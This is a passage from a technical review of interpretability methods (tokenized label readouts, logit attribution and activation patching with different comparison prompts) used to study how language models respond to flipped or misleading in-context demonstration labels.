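On AG News, rotating the labels in the demonstrations lowered the model's accuracy by 42 points, but the model chose the label the demonstrations implied only slightly more often than either of the other wrong labels. Most of the loss therefore looks like confusion, which accuracy alone could not have shown. On MNLI, the model chose the implied label nearly twice as often as the other wrong one, which is some sign that it followed the rotation. A firmer conclusion would require the same breakdown under correct labels, because the model favors some wrong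 answers over others even without the rotation.

Dividing by chance, as Halawi and colleagues do to compare datasets, gives scores of about 0.7 to 0.8 on all three tasks. The rotation can therefore have some influence even when the score is below one, as long as the model still chooses the true label most of the time. The maximum score also grows with the number of labels. A score of two means the model chose the flipped label two thirds of the time with three labels, but half the time with four.

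Krishna Kumar also reports a case in which demonstrations with flipped labels improved accuracy. On Quora question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 78.4% with eight correct ones and 71.6% with eight flipped ones. Krishna Kumar suggests that even corrupted demonstrations carry a useful signal about the task. A simpler possibility is that the model initially had a strong preference for one label and any mixture of demonstrations reduced it. The margin for each item, split by class, would show whether a shared bias or the separation between the classes had changed. All these percentages exclude answers that matched no label. Without demonstrations, such answers made up 5.9% of this model's answers on the question pairs and 12.9% on AG News.

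The paper's best evidence of override comes from ETHOS, a set of comments labelled as hate speech or not. With eight flipped demonstrations, accuracy was 34.6% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, 36.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 35.9% for Gemma-3-1B-IT, compared with 73% to 78% for the same models with correct demonstrations. The classes may not be balanced, since three different models scored between 40.5% and 41.3% without demonstrations, as they would if each gave nearly every comment the same label. But the flipped-label scores are lower still, so the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models probably followed the flipped labels on many items, even though Gemma has only a billion parameters. On the long film reviews of IMDB, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 37.0% with flipped labels, down from 76.0% with correct ones.

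Accuracy doesn't show how close the models that stayed above 50% came to following the flipped labels. Gemma-3-4B-IT still scored 81.6% on SST-2 after eight flipped demonstrations, but its margins between the two labels may have barely changed or may have fallen most of the way to zero.

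## How label words are split into tokens

A margin needs one logit for each label, but the output matrix has one row per token, and a label can take several tokens. If label *T* consists of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, its log-probability is a sum:

log *p*(*T*) = log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + …

Many readouts keep only the first term. Let *r*_T stand for everything after it, which is zero for a one-token label and at most zero for a longer one. Then

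full margin = first-token margin + (*r*_T − *r*_F).

Scoring only first tokens is harmless if *r*_T and *r*_F are both close to zero. When only changes in the margin are measured, the difference between *r*_T and *r*_F just needs to stay the same from prompt to prompt.

### Spaces, capitals and pieces of words

Even finding the right first token takes some care. Kossen and colleagues list the token numbers that two families of models assign to the same text:

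| Text | Falcon | LLaMa and LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 20309, 37 | 673, 29901 |
| "Answer:" and a space | 20309, 37, 204 | 673, 29901, 29871 |
| "Answer: positive" | 20309, 37, 3508 | 673, 29901, 6374 |
| "positive" alone | 28265 | 6374 |

Falcon encodes "positive" as token 3508 when a space precedes it and as token 28265 when none does. The demonstrations contain only token 3508, so a script that looks up the bare word will track a token that never occurs in the prompt. The logit of token 28265 probably still follows the sentiment of the review to some extent, because the two tokens mean the same thing, but it may miss what a copying head adds to token 3508. The script would then overstate the influence of word meaning relative to the demonstrations, and so underestimate override. The same script works in LLaMa, where both forms have the same token number.

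A space at the end of the prompt causes a different problem, because both tokenizers turn it into a separate token that is absent when a label follows. The query then ends differently from every demonstration, which Kossen and colleagues warn can lower accuracy. The final position also moves from the colon to the space, so a lens or patch applied there acts on a different token.

Capital letters matter for a similar reason. Halawi and colleagues labelled film reviews "Positive" and "Negative", while Liu used lower case. A tokenizer that can reproduce its input exactly can't give "Positive" and "positive" the same tokens, so a readout copied from one study to the other would measure the wrong pair of tokens.

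The tokenizer may also split one label and leave its rival whole. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, list the first token of every label they used in four models. Some of their examples:

| Label | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | pos | positive | positive |
| negative | negative | negative | negative | negative |
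| entailment | en | ent | en | ent |
| not entailment | not | not | not | not |
| sports | sports | s | sports | sports |
| sci/tech | sci | sc | sci | sci |
| innovation | innovation | inn | innovation | inn |

Mistral may split "positive" because the prompt format puts the label directly after the colon without a space. The split means that the first-token probabilities of the two film-review labels are not directly comparable. The probability of "pos" includes every word that begins with that piece, while the probability of "negative" includes only "negative" and whatever might follow it. If "pos" continued as "positive" only 30% of the time, the first-token margin would overstate the lead of "positive" by 1.2 logits.

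### The case for scoring the first token

Kossen and colleagues ran into this problem on a task with the labels "objective" and "subjective". The LLaMa tokenizer keeps "objective" whole but splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive". For "subjective", they scored only "subject", and they rescaled the probabilities of the labels' first tokens to sum to one. This assumes that no two labels share a first token, which they call fairly harmless. They argue that once the model has produced "subject", the rest of the label is practically settled, so the first token is enough to show which class the model chose.

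They tested this on LLaMa-7B. Once "subjective" had appeared in the prompt, the probability of "ive" after "subject", measured over the whole vocabulary, averaged 0.9998 over the next 12 occurrences, with a spread of 0.0003. The neglected term is therefore about 0.0002 nats, far too small to affect any margin of interest. The same should hold under flipped labels, since flipping changes which sentences "subjective" follows but not how it is spelled. The argument is convincing for the output of a model that has seen both labels in its prompt.

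When the prompt contains no demonstrations, the token "subject" after a bare "Answer:" could just as well begin "subject to" or "subject matter". Kossen and colleagues include this case when they plot accuracy from zero demonstrations upwards. If "ive" follows "subject" only 5% of the time, the first-token margin overstates the model's initial lean towards "subjective" by 3 logits. This error vanishes once the label has appeared, so subtracting the zero-demonstration margin from a later one would underestimate the shift towards "subjective" by the same 3 logits.

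The problem also occurs in prompts with many demonstrations when they all have the same label. If all eight demonstrations are labeled "objective", "subjective" never appears in the prompt, so the figure of 0.9998 does not apply. Liu's main experiments avoid this problem because all their labels, such as "cat" and "dog", are single tokens.

Calibration doesn't reliably fix these problems. Kossen and colleagues found that dividing each label's probability by a prior probability rarely helped and sometimes hurt, particularly on tasks with multi-token labels. Perhaps a prior for the token "subject" also includes the probability of its other continuations.

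The argument has another gap at intermediate layers. The 0.9998 comes from the model's output at the position of "subject". A lens at the final position instead uses the output matrix's row for "subject", which is the same for every phrase and split word that begins with that token. The demonstrations have made the alternatives very unlikely by the last layer, but they may not have done so by layer 10. A sentence about school subjects could therefore raise the logit there without the model favouring the label. This error varies with the input, so subtracting the average margin doesn't remove it.

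Decoding the second piece at layer 10 requires adding "subject" to the prompt and reading the next position. A split label therefore has a separate curve for each token, each taken from a different position. The sum of these curves doesn't correspond to any single state in the model.

### "Very positive" and "very negative"

When two labels share their first token, scoring that token alone can't tell them apart. Liu tested such a case with the labels "very positive" and "very negative", using 20 reviews and ten random seeds per condition. The table gives the probability of "very" at the final position, then the probability of "positive" after "very" is added to the prompt.

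| Demonstrations | "very": Pythia-1B | "very": Llama-3.2-1B | "very": Qwen3-8B | then "positive": Pythia-1B | then "positive": Llama-3.2-1B | then "positive": Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "very positive" | 0.766 | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.795 | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| All "very negative" | 0.815 | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.057 | 0.171 | 0.050 |
| Both, balanced | 0.735 | 0.976 | 0.944 | 0.316 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
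| All "positive" | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.288 | 0.328 | 0.387 |

With the two-word labels "very positive" and "very negative", the models give "very" a probability of 0.74 to 0.98 whichever label the demonstrations use. The demonstrations' labels make a large difference only to the next token, where "positive" gets 0.80 to 0.86 after "very positive" demonstrations and 0.05 to 0.17 after "very negative" ones. Switching all the demonstrations from one label to the other changes the log-odds of "very" by less than half a nat in each model and those of "positive" by 3.4 to 4.7 nats.

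If a researcher decodes the final position layer by layer, the margin between the two labels' first tokens will be zero at every layer, because both tokens are "very". The probability of "very" would rise at some depth, to almost the same level for misleading and balanced demonstrations. That rise would only show where the model becomes ready to repeat the first word of the labels. The researcher might mistake that layer for the place of the override, or conclude that the labels have no effect.

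A patch at the final position has a similar limitation. The model chooses the polarity one token later, where its attention heads can read the demonstrations' labels directly, bypassing the patched position. To find the layers responsible, researchers need to add "very" to both prompts and decode or patch at that token. They could also compare "positive" with "negative" at the colon, where neither is the next word, to check whether the polarity is already readable there.

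Liu separates format fixation (adopting the "very …" template) from content fixation (choosing the polarity). Liu argues that the last row of the table rules out word copying, because one-word labels leave the probability of "very" near zero even though "positive" occurs in both kinds of label. But "very" doesn't occur in the one-word labels. A head that copies whatever token follows the colon would produce "very" from the "very …" labels and "positive" from the one-word labels, as observed. The high probability of "very" therefore shows that the model adopted the first word of the labels, but the experiment doesn't establish anything more abstract.

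The balanced row also makes the polarity result harder to interpret. Liu says that balanced demonstrations lead to the correct polarity, but a probability of 0.001 for "positive" in Qwen is correct only if the test reviews were negative. If Liu used the same reviews for the other rows, the "very negative" demonstrations agreed with them and only the "very positive" ones conflicted. The high values in the first row would still suggest that the label overrode the reviews' sentiment.

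### Moving an answer between sets of labels

Tao and colleagues ask whether a model works out its answer before it chooses a word for it. They call the two steps the inference function and the verbalization function. The test is a patch between prompts with different labels:

1. In the source run, the demonstrations use "true" and "false" for whether one sentence follows from another. The model answers the query with "true".
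2. In the receiving run, the task is the same but the labels are "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The query is different, and the model answers it with "dog".
3. The researchers copy the residual stream at the final position, after some layer, from the source run into the receiving run and let the remaining layers finish.

The answer stays "dog" if the patch has no effect and becomes "true" if the patch carries over the finished word. The outcome of interest is "cat", the source query's answer expressed in the receiving prompt's labels. The flip rate is the share of cases with this outcome, and Tao and colleagues treat 70% as adequate evidence.

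In Gemma-7B, patches up to layer 17 mostly left the answer as "dog". At layers 18 to 20, nearly all label sets reached a flip rate of 70%, and from layer 21 the answer gradually shifted to the source's own word. The table shows the approximate range of layers at which the answer changed to the new labels.

| Model | Layers in total | Sentence pairs, cat/dog | Film reviews, cat/dog | News topics, four new words |
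|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–21 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 15–19 | 17 | 17–19 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 24–29 | 24–27 | 25–34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 34–52 | 39–52 | 35–48 |

The copied state might contain only a description of the source query, which the later layers then solve again. To check this, Tao and colleagues gave the source run a different task on the same kind of sentence pairs, such as telling government files from fiction, and kept the receiving run on the original task. The receiving run still gave the source's answer, beginning at about the same layers in most cases. The flip rates varied more in this experiment, and they regard it only as supporting evidence.

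A readout based on label tokens can therefore detect the answer late. At layer 18 of Gemma-7B, the state already contains enough information for later layers to produce "cat", but a lens may not rank "cat" above "dog" until the model converts its answer into output tokens.

It is unclear how abstract the middle-layer answer is, because the patches always went from the ordinary labels to the new ones. The state could contain an answer independent of any label, or the ordinary word "true", which later layers translate. The label sets also don't include a flipped pair. For override, the obvious next experiment would be to copy the state for a positive review from a run with correct labels into one with flipped labels. If the two steps are separate there too, copying the state at some middle layer should make the model answer "negative".

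The labels must have different first tokens because the method scores only the first token the model generates. Exact scoring also misses some sensible answers. On the news topics, patched models sometimes produced "science" or "technology", which match the label "sci/tech" in meaning but not its first token, "sci". Others produced "politics" for "world". These patches preserved the class, but the scoring counted the answers as neither the old label nor the new one.

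### From one pair of words to a synonymous pair

A common way to find important heads is direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output *a* by the output-matrix row of a label word. Ignoring the final normalization's scaling, the head's direct contribution to the margin is (*w*_T − *w*_F) · *a*. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, point out that this ties the result to particular words. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with "favourable" and "unfavourable" leaves the task unchanged but uses different rows, so a head can contribute strongly to the margin for the first pair and hardly at all for the second. If the tokenizer splits "unfavourable", the attribution covers only part of the word.

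They propose to measure how much of a head's output falls within the subspace that the label rows span together. With those rows as the columns of a matrix *W*, the projection onto this subspace is

*P* = *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹*W*ᵀ,

and each head gets two scores:

recognition score = ‖*Pa*‖

learning score = average over wrong labels *F* of (*w*_T − *w*_F) · *a*, divided by ‖*Pa*‖.

Task-subspace logit attribution gives each head two scores. The recognition score is high when the head writes a lot in the label subspace, regardless of which label the output promotes. The learning score measures how closely that output aligns with the direction from the wrong labels to the right one.

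The subspace may also cover other words that could serve as labels, especially close synonyms, because models tend to encode related meanings in shared subspaces. But two labels span only a plane in a space of several thousand dimensions, so a word like "favourable" will usually lie partly outside it.

When Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads by recognition score in Llama3-8B, the share of answers within the label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, on average over seven datasets. After they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", the learning heads still mattered, but removing the recognition heads had little effect. They take this as confirmation that the recognition heads handle the original label set. It also means that a recognition head found with one set of labels may be irrelevant with another, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that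 the top recognition heads overlap more across datasets than the top learning heads do.

The learning score can mislead a search for the heads behind an override because it ignores the size of a head's output. Suppose the two label rows are perpendicular and have length one. A head that adds 3 to the right label's logit and 1 to the wrong label's raises the margin by 2 and scores 0.63. A head that adds 0.1 to the right label's logit and subtracts 0.1 from the wrong label's raises the margin by only 0.2 but scores 1.41. The second head scores higher because its output is better aligned with the difference between the label rows, even though the first raises the margin ten times as much.

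The subspace does not help either when labels share a first token. If the first token of both labels is "very", the two columns of *W* are identical, so *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse and the direction from one label to the other has length zero.

### Scoring the whole label

Gao and Gao score each label over all its tokens. For "very positive" against "very negative", the probability of "very" appears in both sums and cancels, so full scoring automatically compares the informative tokens, "positive" and "negative", after "very". It also removes the advantage that "pos" would have over "negative" in Mistral.

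Their labels hardly test this, since every one except "zorp" is a single token in all three main models. For a two-token label, they state that the first token carries the key, meaning the class of the preceding sentence. This agrees with Kossen and colleagues: the model retrieves the first token by matching classes and can then complete the word by ordinary copying. It also suggests where to patch, since a two-token label has two label positions.

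The arrangement could not work the same way for "very positive". If every label starts with the token "very", a head that finds the matching demonstration and copies the label's first token retrieves "very" for either class. The second token has to supply the polarity, so either that token carries a key too or the model finds it in some other way. This case would be a good test of the memory account.

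Full scoring doesn't show which position produced an effect, though. Gao and Gao divide the margin among heads and layers using a single logit difference at the final position. The parts add up to the model's margin with a mean error of about 0.05 nats, so later tokens can't have contributed much on those prompts. With "very" labels, the same calculation would give zero for every component.

### Checks before looking for a layer

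Nearly all of these problems show up in tests that take a few minutes and need no patching:

1. Encode the whole prompt with each label attached, and take the label's token numbers from there. The encoding of the prompt alone should match the beginning of the longer encoding exactly. With Falcon, "Answer:" passes this test and "Answer:" followed by a space fails it.
2. Compare the labels' first tokens. If they are the same, add the shared tokens to the prompt and do all decoding and patching at the position where the labels diverge.
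3. If a label takes several tokens, measure the probability of the later ones given the first in every condition, including prompts with no demonstrations and prompts in which that label never appears. Where the resulting difference between the two labels is not small compared with the effect under study, use the full margin.
4. Print the ten highest-scoring tokens at the output and at a few of the decoded layers. Capitalized forms, missing spaces and answers like "science" for "sci" are easy to spot there.
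5. Repeat the main measurement with a second pair of labels that means the same and, if possible, splits differently. If the top layers or heads change, the result depends on the choice of words.

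## Which comparison prompt a patching experiment uses

A patching experiment measures a difference between two prompts. A component that does the same thing on both scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that handle the person, but not the ones that register that the answer should be a country. In work on label override, one of the two prompts has misleading labels. Researchers can choose the other freely, and their choice can change which parts of the model they find.

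### The procedure and the recovery formula

Suppose a model sees eight demonstrations that all have the label "cat", then a description of a dog, and answers "cat". An experiment that tries to restore "dog" has four steps:

1. Run the model on a comparison prompt, such as the same query after demonstrations with correct labels, and save its activations. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on the misleading prompt and record the output.
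3. Run it on the misleading prompt again, but overwrite one activation (for instance, the attention output of layer 7 at the final position) with the saved one. The later layers then work with the altered value.
4. Compare the new output with the outputs of the first two runs.

If *M* is some measure of the true answer, such as its probability or its margin, then

recovery = (*M*_patched − *M*_misleading) / (*M*_comparison − *M*_misleading).

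Recovery is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the output reaches the level of the comparison prompt. It can also be negative or greater than 1. If the two prompts produce nearly the same output, the gap between them, which is the denominator, is close to zero and the score means little. With a gap of 0.01, a change of 0.005 in the probability would give a recovery of 0.5. Liu excluded observations with a gap below 0.01, which removed only 3 of 400 in Pythia-1B, where the average gap was 0.39.

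### Restoring and disrupting

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the misleading run into the run with correct labels, and see which patches break the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the restoring direction denoising. Successful denoising shows that the copied activity is *sufficient* to restore the right answer, while successful noising shows that the activity it replaced was *necessary* to maintain it.

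"Sufficient" and "necessary" are easy to confuse in a study of override, because there are two behaviours to explain, the true answer and the override. If a restoring patch brings back "dog", the copied activity was sufficient for the true answer, and the activity it replaced was necessary for the override. To show that a layer's activity is sufficient to *produce* an override, a researcher has to copy it from a misleading run into a run with correct labels and get the wrong answer. Liu's patches do not test this, because they all go from the control run into the misleading run.

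The two directions can also identify different components. Suppose word meaning contributes +3 logits to the margin, and two heads each contribute −4 under misleading labels and 0 under correct ones. The margin is then +3 with correct labels and −5 with misleading ones. Restoring one head in the misleading run raises the margin to −1, which is still the wrong answer, so a researcher who counts right answers would conclude that neither head matters. Copying one head's misleading activity into the correct run also gives −1, so each head seems able to cause the override by itself. The two directions agree if the researcher measures the change in margin instead, because each patch closes half of the eight-logit gap. If the heads' effects interact rather than add, the two directions can disagree on the margin as well.

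Restoring a component's activation also restores the results of the earlier computation it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron recognizes the combination. If the comparison run uses random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does not, because the model still lacks "Peace". High recovery at a late layer may therefore reflect computation from much earlier in the source run.

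### Noise, replaced words and shifted activations

Zhang and Nanda compared two of the several ways to produce the second run, using factual recall in GPT-2 XL. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, the vectors the model looks up for their tokens. The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation among embeddings. The other replaces the key words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

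They then restored MLP outputs at the last token of the landmark's name, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with earlier claims that the model retrieves facts there. With replaced names, that peak was hardly noticeable, whether they scored by probability or by logit difference. The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement for every number of layers they tried patching together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

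The choice also changed which attention heads Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. When they scored by probability and replaced the repeated name, they found one of three known heads that copy the right name, and neither of two heads that detect repeated names. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, they found one of the two detectors and none of the copying heads. Noise also made another head in the first layer look harmful, although earlier research had found that it helps. That head reads the embeddings almost directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that ordinary text produces, though they call their evidence tentative, and they recommend replacing words instead.

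The same concern would apply to adding noise to the labels in a film prompt. The label positions would then hold vectors that match no word, so the model would have neither correct nor flipped labels to use. Restoring activations from a run with readable labels could locate any part of the model that processes labels, including parts that work the same way for correct and flipped ones.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, use no comparison prompt. They argue that counterfactual prompts work poorly for studying in-context learning because models use in-context learning on most inputs. Their main experiments use Mistral-7B and film reviews with unrelated labels such as "far" and "boo". At each layer, they computed the three principal components of the activations (the directions of greatest variation) and decoded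 them with the output matrix. They selected the component that best matched task words such as "happy" and "sad", and the match was strongest at layer 15. They then shifted one head's activation at a time along that direction and measured the relative change in the correct label's logit. About 5% of the heads had a significant effect, and these heads mostly attended to the labels of demonstrations in the same class as the query.

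Sun and colleagues call this the first method for studying causal effects in language models without counterfactual samples. That seems too strong, since noise and ablation don't need a second text either. More importantly, the chosen direction plays the role of the comparison prompt. A shift along a sentiment direction finds heads that respond to a change in sentiment. It may well miss a head that copies the latest label whatever the reviews are about, and such a head could cause much of the effect of misleading labels.

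### What each comparison can show

Even carefully matched comparison prompts can give very different results. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how models answer multiple-choice questions. In one task, the model is told that an object is white and must choose its colour from "(A) white", "(B) grey", "(C) black" and "(D) brown". They used two kinds of comparison prompt, both of which change the correct letter. One swaps the correct answer's letter with another, so that "white" might follow "(C)". The other keeps the letters in order and swaps "white" with another colour.

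Each patch copied the residual stream at the newline after an option in the original prompt into the changed prompt. The options no longer lined up between the two prompts, so they had to be matched either by letter or by content. The table gives the share of the gap in the original letter's logit that each patch closed.

| Options matched by | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, letters moved | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, contents moved | Qwen3-8B, letters moved | Qwen3-8B, contents moved |
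|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 94% | 18% | 72% | 91% |
| Content | 102% | 70% | 76% | 71% |

In the Llama model, copying by letter nearly restores the original answer when the letters have moved, but does little when the contents have moved. In Qwen3-8B the order is reversed. A researcher who ran only one of these comparisons could conclude that the newline holds what the model needs or that it doesn't, depending on which one they ran. When the contents have moved, matching by content works much better than matching by letter only in the Llama model, although Wong and colleagues state this without limiting it to that model. They remark that the counterfactual prompt essentially defines the task in such experiments, and their numbers support this.

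For label override, the misleading prompt may have flipped or homogeneous labels. The table lists seven possible comparisons.

| Comparison prompt | Difference from flipped labels | Difference from eight "cat" labels | What a successful patch can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Every label | Some labels are now "dog" | The activity depends on the labels and can restore the true answer. It may carry a rule, a copied word or a finished answer. |
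| Random labels | About half the labels, and there is no consistent rule | About half the labels, and there is less repetition | The activity depends on consistency or repetition, if the two prompts also have the same last label and the same words as labels. |
| No demonstrations | All demonstrations, the format and the length | The same | The model's activity without demonstrations can bring back the ordinary answer. The patch can't show which feature of the demonstrations had displaced it. |
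| Labels exchanged throughout | Every label | All eight labels are "dog" | Where the model carries the identity of the label words. |
| Unrelated words as labels | Every label word, but not the grouping of the reviews | The repeated word, but not the repetition | Where the ordinary meaning of the label words, or their identity, affects the answer. |
| One sentence changed to the other class | One review | One description | Where the model stores the class of a demonstration and connects it with the label. |
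| Query of the other class | The query | The query | Where the model represents the query's class and how that reaches the answer. |

When a task has two labels, swapping them throughout a flipped prompt produces the correctly labeled prompt, so comparing against the swapped prompt and comparing against the correct one are the same experiment. The two comparisons differ when every example has the same label, because swapping then turns eight "cat" labels into eight "dog" labels and keeps the repetition.

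After eight "cat" labels, most of the models that Liu tested answer "cat" to nearly everything, so changing the query or one description barely changes the output and leaves almost nothing for patching to recover. With unrelated labels, the source run answers "foo" or "bar", so its margin between "positive" and "negative" is not a meaningful target. A researcher would have to track all four words separately.

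### Liu's three layers in Pythia-1B

In Liu's main patching experiment, copying the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a balanced-label run on the same query raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control's 0.443. Liu reports 98.4% recovery (confidence interval 84% to 112%). Recovery calculated from the average probabilities is 97.0%, so Liu presumably averaged over items in some other way. Recovery was positive for 99.7% of items.

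To check that these layers were special, Liu patched all 560 possible sets of three layers. The average set recovered 18.0%, and only 1.4% of the sets exceeded 80%. Layers 7, 10 and 11 ranked second at 113.5%, behind layers 7, 8 and 11 at 125.4%, and layer 7 was in each of the ten highest-ranked sets. This is good evidence that the effect of this particular patch is concentrated in a few layers. The exact rank means less, because a set that overshoots the control's output ranks above one that matches it, and the top set is further from that output than the second.

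Liu then tested the same three layers on four groups of random seeds, where each seed puts the eight demonstrations in a different order. Recovery was 95.3%, 95.3% and 104.1% in the three groups that were not used in the search over all 560 sets, and 116.8% in the group that overlapped with it. The finding therefore holds when the order of the demonstrations changes. But every comparison was between balanced labels and a single repeated label, so neither the ranking nor this test can show what the patch transfers.

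At least two processes could produce a recovery of 98.4%. The misleading run may have already computed "dog" before these layers suppress it, in which case the patch switches the suppression off. Liu's "encode-then-override" account requires something like this. Alternatively, the patch may copy in the answer from the run with balanced labels, where four of the eight label positions contain "dog" and attention can carry that word to the final position. In the misleading prompt, none of the label positions contain "dog".

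Liu's own results give some reason to favour the second explanation in Pythia-1B. In one condition of the four-animal version, the demonstrations are labelled "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", which removes the repetition without introducing the right answer as a label.

| Average probability of "dog" for dog descriptions | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels "cat" | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
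| "Cat", "bird" and "fish", no "dog" | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
| Balanced, including "dog" | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |
| Share of the gap closed without any "dog" label | −4% | 61% | 49% |

In Pythia-1B, more varied labels help only if "dog" is one of them. If a repeated label were suppressing an answer that the model had already computed, at least some of that answer should return when the repetition ends. It does return in Llama and Qwen, where half or more of the gap closes without any "dog" label. The varied labels could suppress "dog" in Pythia by some other means, and this comparison changes the prompt rather than patching the model. But Liu's main patching result comes from Pythia-1B, where the right answer seems to depend most on the right word appearing among the labels.

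Llama-3.2-1B would therefore be a better model for testing suppression. A researcher could copy activations from the run with "cat", "bird" and "fish" labels into the run with eight "cat" labels. If "dog" became much more likely, the patch could not have copied it from a label position, because neither prompt has "dog" there. The same experiment would be useless in Pythia-1B, because "dog" has an even lower probability in the source run than in the misleading run.

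When Liu replaced each item's control activations with the average over the other items, recovery rose by 9.7 points to 108.1%. Liu treats the increase as a small upward bias from averaging. But an average over other descriptions can't contain an answer that the control run worked out from the current description. If the averaged items were all dog descriptions, as Liu's scoring suggests, the average could still contain a general push towards "dog". It could equally contain a general signal that switches suppression off, and either could explain the recovery. Copying the same average into runs on cat descriptions would help to distinguish the two. A push towards "dog" should make the model call cats dogs, whereas ending the suppression should leave "cat" as the answer.

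A more direct test is a control in which the two runs have queries of different classes. Suppose the source run has balanced labels and a *cat* description, and the receiving run has eight "cat" labels and a *dog* description. The model will still answer "cat" if the patch carries over the source query's answer, but it should answer "dog", in line with its own query, if the patch ends the suppression. With only two animals, though, the model could also answer "cat" because the patch did nothing, or "dog" because of a recent "dog" label in the source prompt.

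An experiment can distinguish all these cases by using four different animals. The receiving prompt could have eight "cat" labels and a dog description, while the source prompt has balanced labels, a fish as its last demonstration and a bird description as its query.

| Answer after the patch | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cat | The patch did not affect the override. |
| Dog | The patch ended the suppression, and the receiving run's own answer came through. |
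| Bird | The patch imported the source run's answer to its own query. |
| Fish | The patch imported the latest label. |

Only source runs that answer "bird" would be suitable. The test is also better at confirming an import than at ruling out suppression, because the patched layers may be the ones that bring information about the dog description to the final position. Overwriting them would then destroy the answer the researcher hopes to uncover.

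### Matched prompts in Gao and Gao

Gao and Gao designed each comparison to change a single property. The prompts in each pair match token for token outside one span, so an activation can be copied from one prompt to the corresponding position in the other. They patched from the changed prompt into the original and measured how far the answer moved towards the changed prompt's answer. The results below are for Qwen3-4B with unrelated labels, in nats. The rows come from different sets of prompts, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

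| Change to the prompt | Effect on the margin | What patching found |
|---|---|---|
| The two labels exchanged throughout | −7.18 | Values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carry 86% of the effect |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | Keys and values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carry −2.35 |
| One sentence replaced by another of the same class | +0.08 | No patch moves the margin by more than 0.06 |
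| The query replaced by one of the other class | −1.33 | Attention outputs at the final position in layers 21 to 29 carry −1.10 |

In Gao and Gao's account, exchanging the labels acts through the values and changing a sentence acts through the keys. To separate the two, they patched only the eight heads that attend most selectively to matching labels. After the label exchange, patching these heads' values moved the margin by −2.16, while patching their keys moved it by +0.56, in the wrong direction. After the sentence change, patching the keys moved it by −0.55 and patching the values moved it by only +0.10.

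The evidence for the keys is weaker than the evidence for the values. The paper's text attributes the −2.35 to keys alone, but its table of effects lists keys and values together. The clearest measurement is therefore the one for the eight heads' keys, which account for about a fifth of the sentence effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the whole sentence change moved the margin by only −0.23 nats. Copying the keys and values at the label positions moved it by −0.15 in layers 7 to 13 and by the same amount in layers 14 to 20, but had almost no effect in the first seven or last seven layers.

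The same-class replacement matters because any new sentence changes thousands of activations. A replacement of the same class and length leaves the answer almost unchanged, so the effect of the other replacements must come from their class rather than the change in wording. A similar check for Liu's experiment would copy layers 7, 10 and 11 from another prompt with eight "cat" labels, and "dog" should then remain improbable.

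Gao and Gao used another pair of prompts to find the signal that a label has occurred more than once. They replaced the repeated labels with new words, so that every label occurred only once, and then copied what certain heads in layers 20 to 23 read from the label positions. The values carried 93% to 100% of the difference in the signal, and the keys only 3% to 10%. So in one model, experiments that changed the prompt in different ways found signals for the label's identity, the sentence's class, the query's class and repetition. All four contribute to the answer, and a researcher who uses only one comparison prompt might well mistake one of them for the whole mechanism.

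The label exchange is especially relevant to override because exchanging two labels turns correct labels into flipped ones. Gao and Gao found a large effect with words like "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning to override. Patching between correct and flipped film labels would probably identify the same values at the label positions, even if nothing in the model dealt specifically with the conflict. To isolate that conflict, a researcher could run the exchange once with "positive" and "negative" and once with "foo" and "bar", then look for components whose effect differs.

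### Why patching every layer proves nothing

When Gao and Gao copied the keys and values at the label positions in every layer, the margin moved by −7.18 nats, exactly as much as when they exchanged the labels in the prompt. The match was also exact in the other two models, at −5.55 nats in SmolLM3-3B and −4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. Gao and Gao explain that any transformer would produce this match, even one with random weights, so it does not show that the label positions hold the relevant information.

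To see why, let *S* be the set of label positions. Everywhere else, the two prompts have the same tokens, so the vectors that enter the first layer are the same. At a position *i* outside *S*, an attention head computes

output at *i* = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ,

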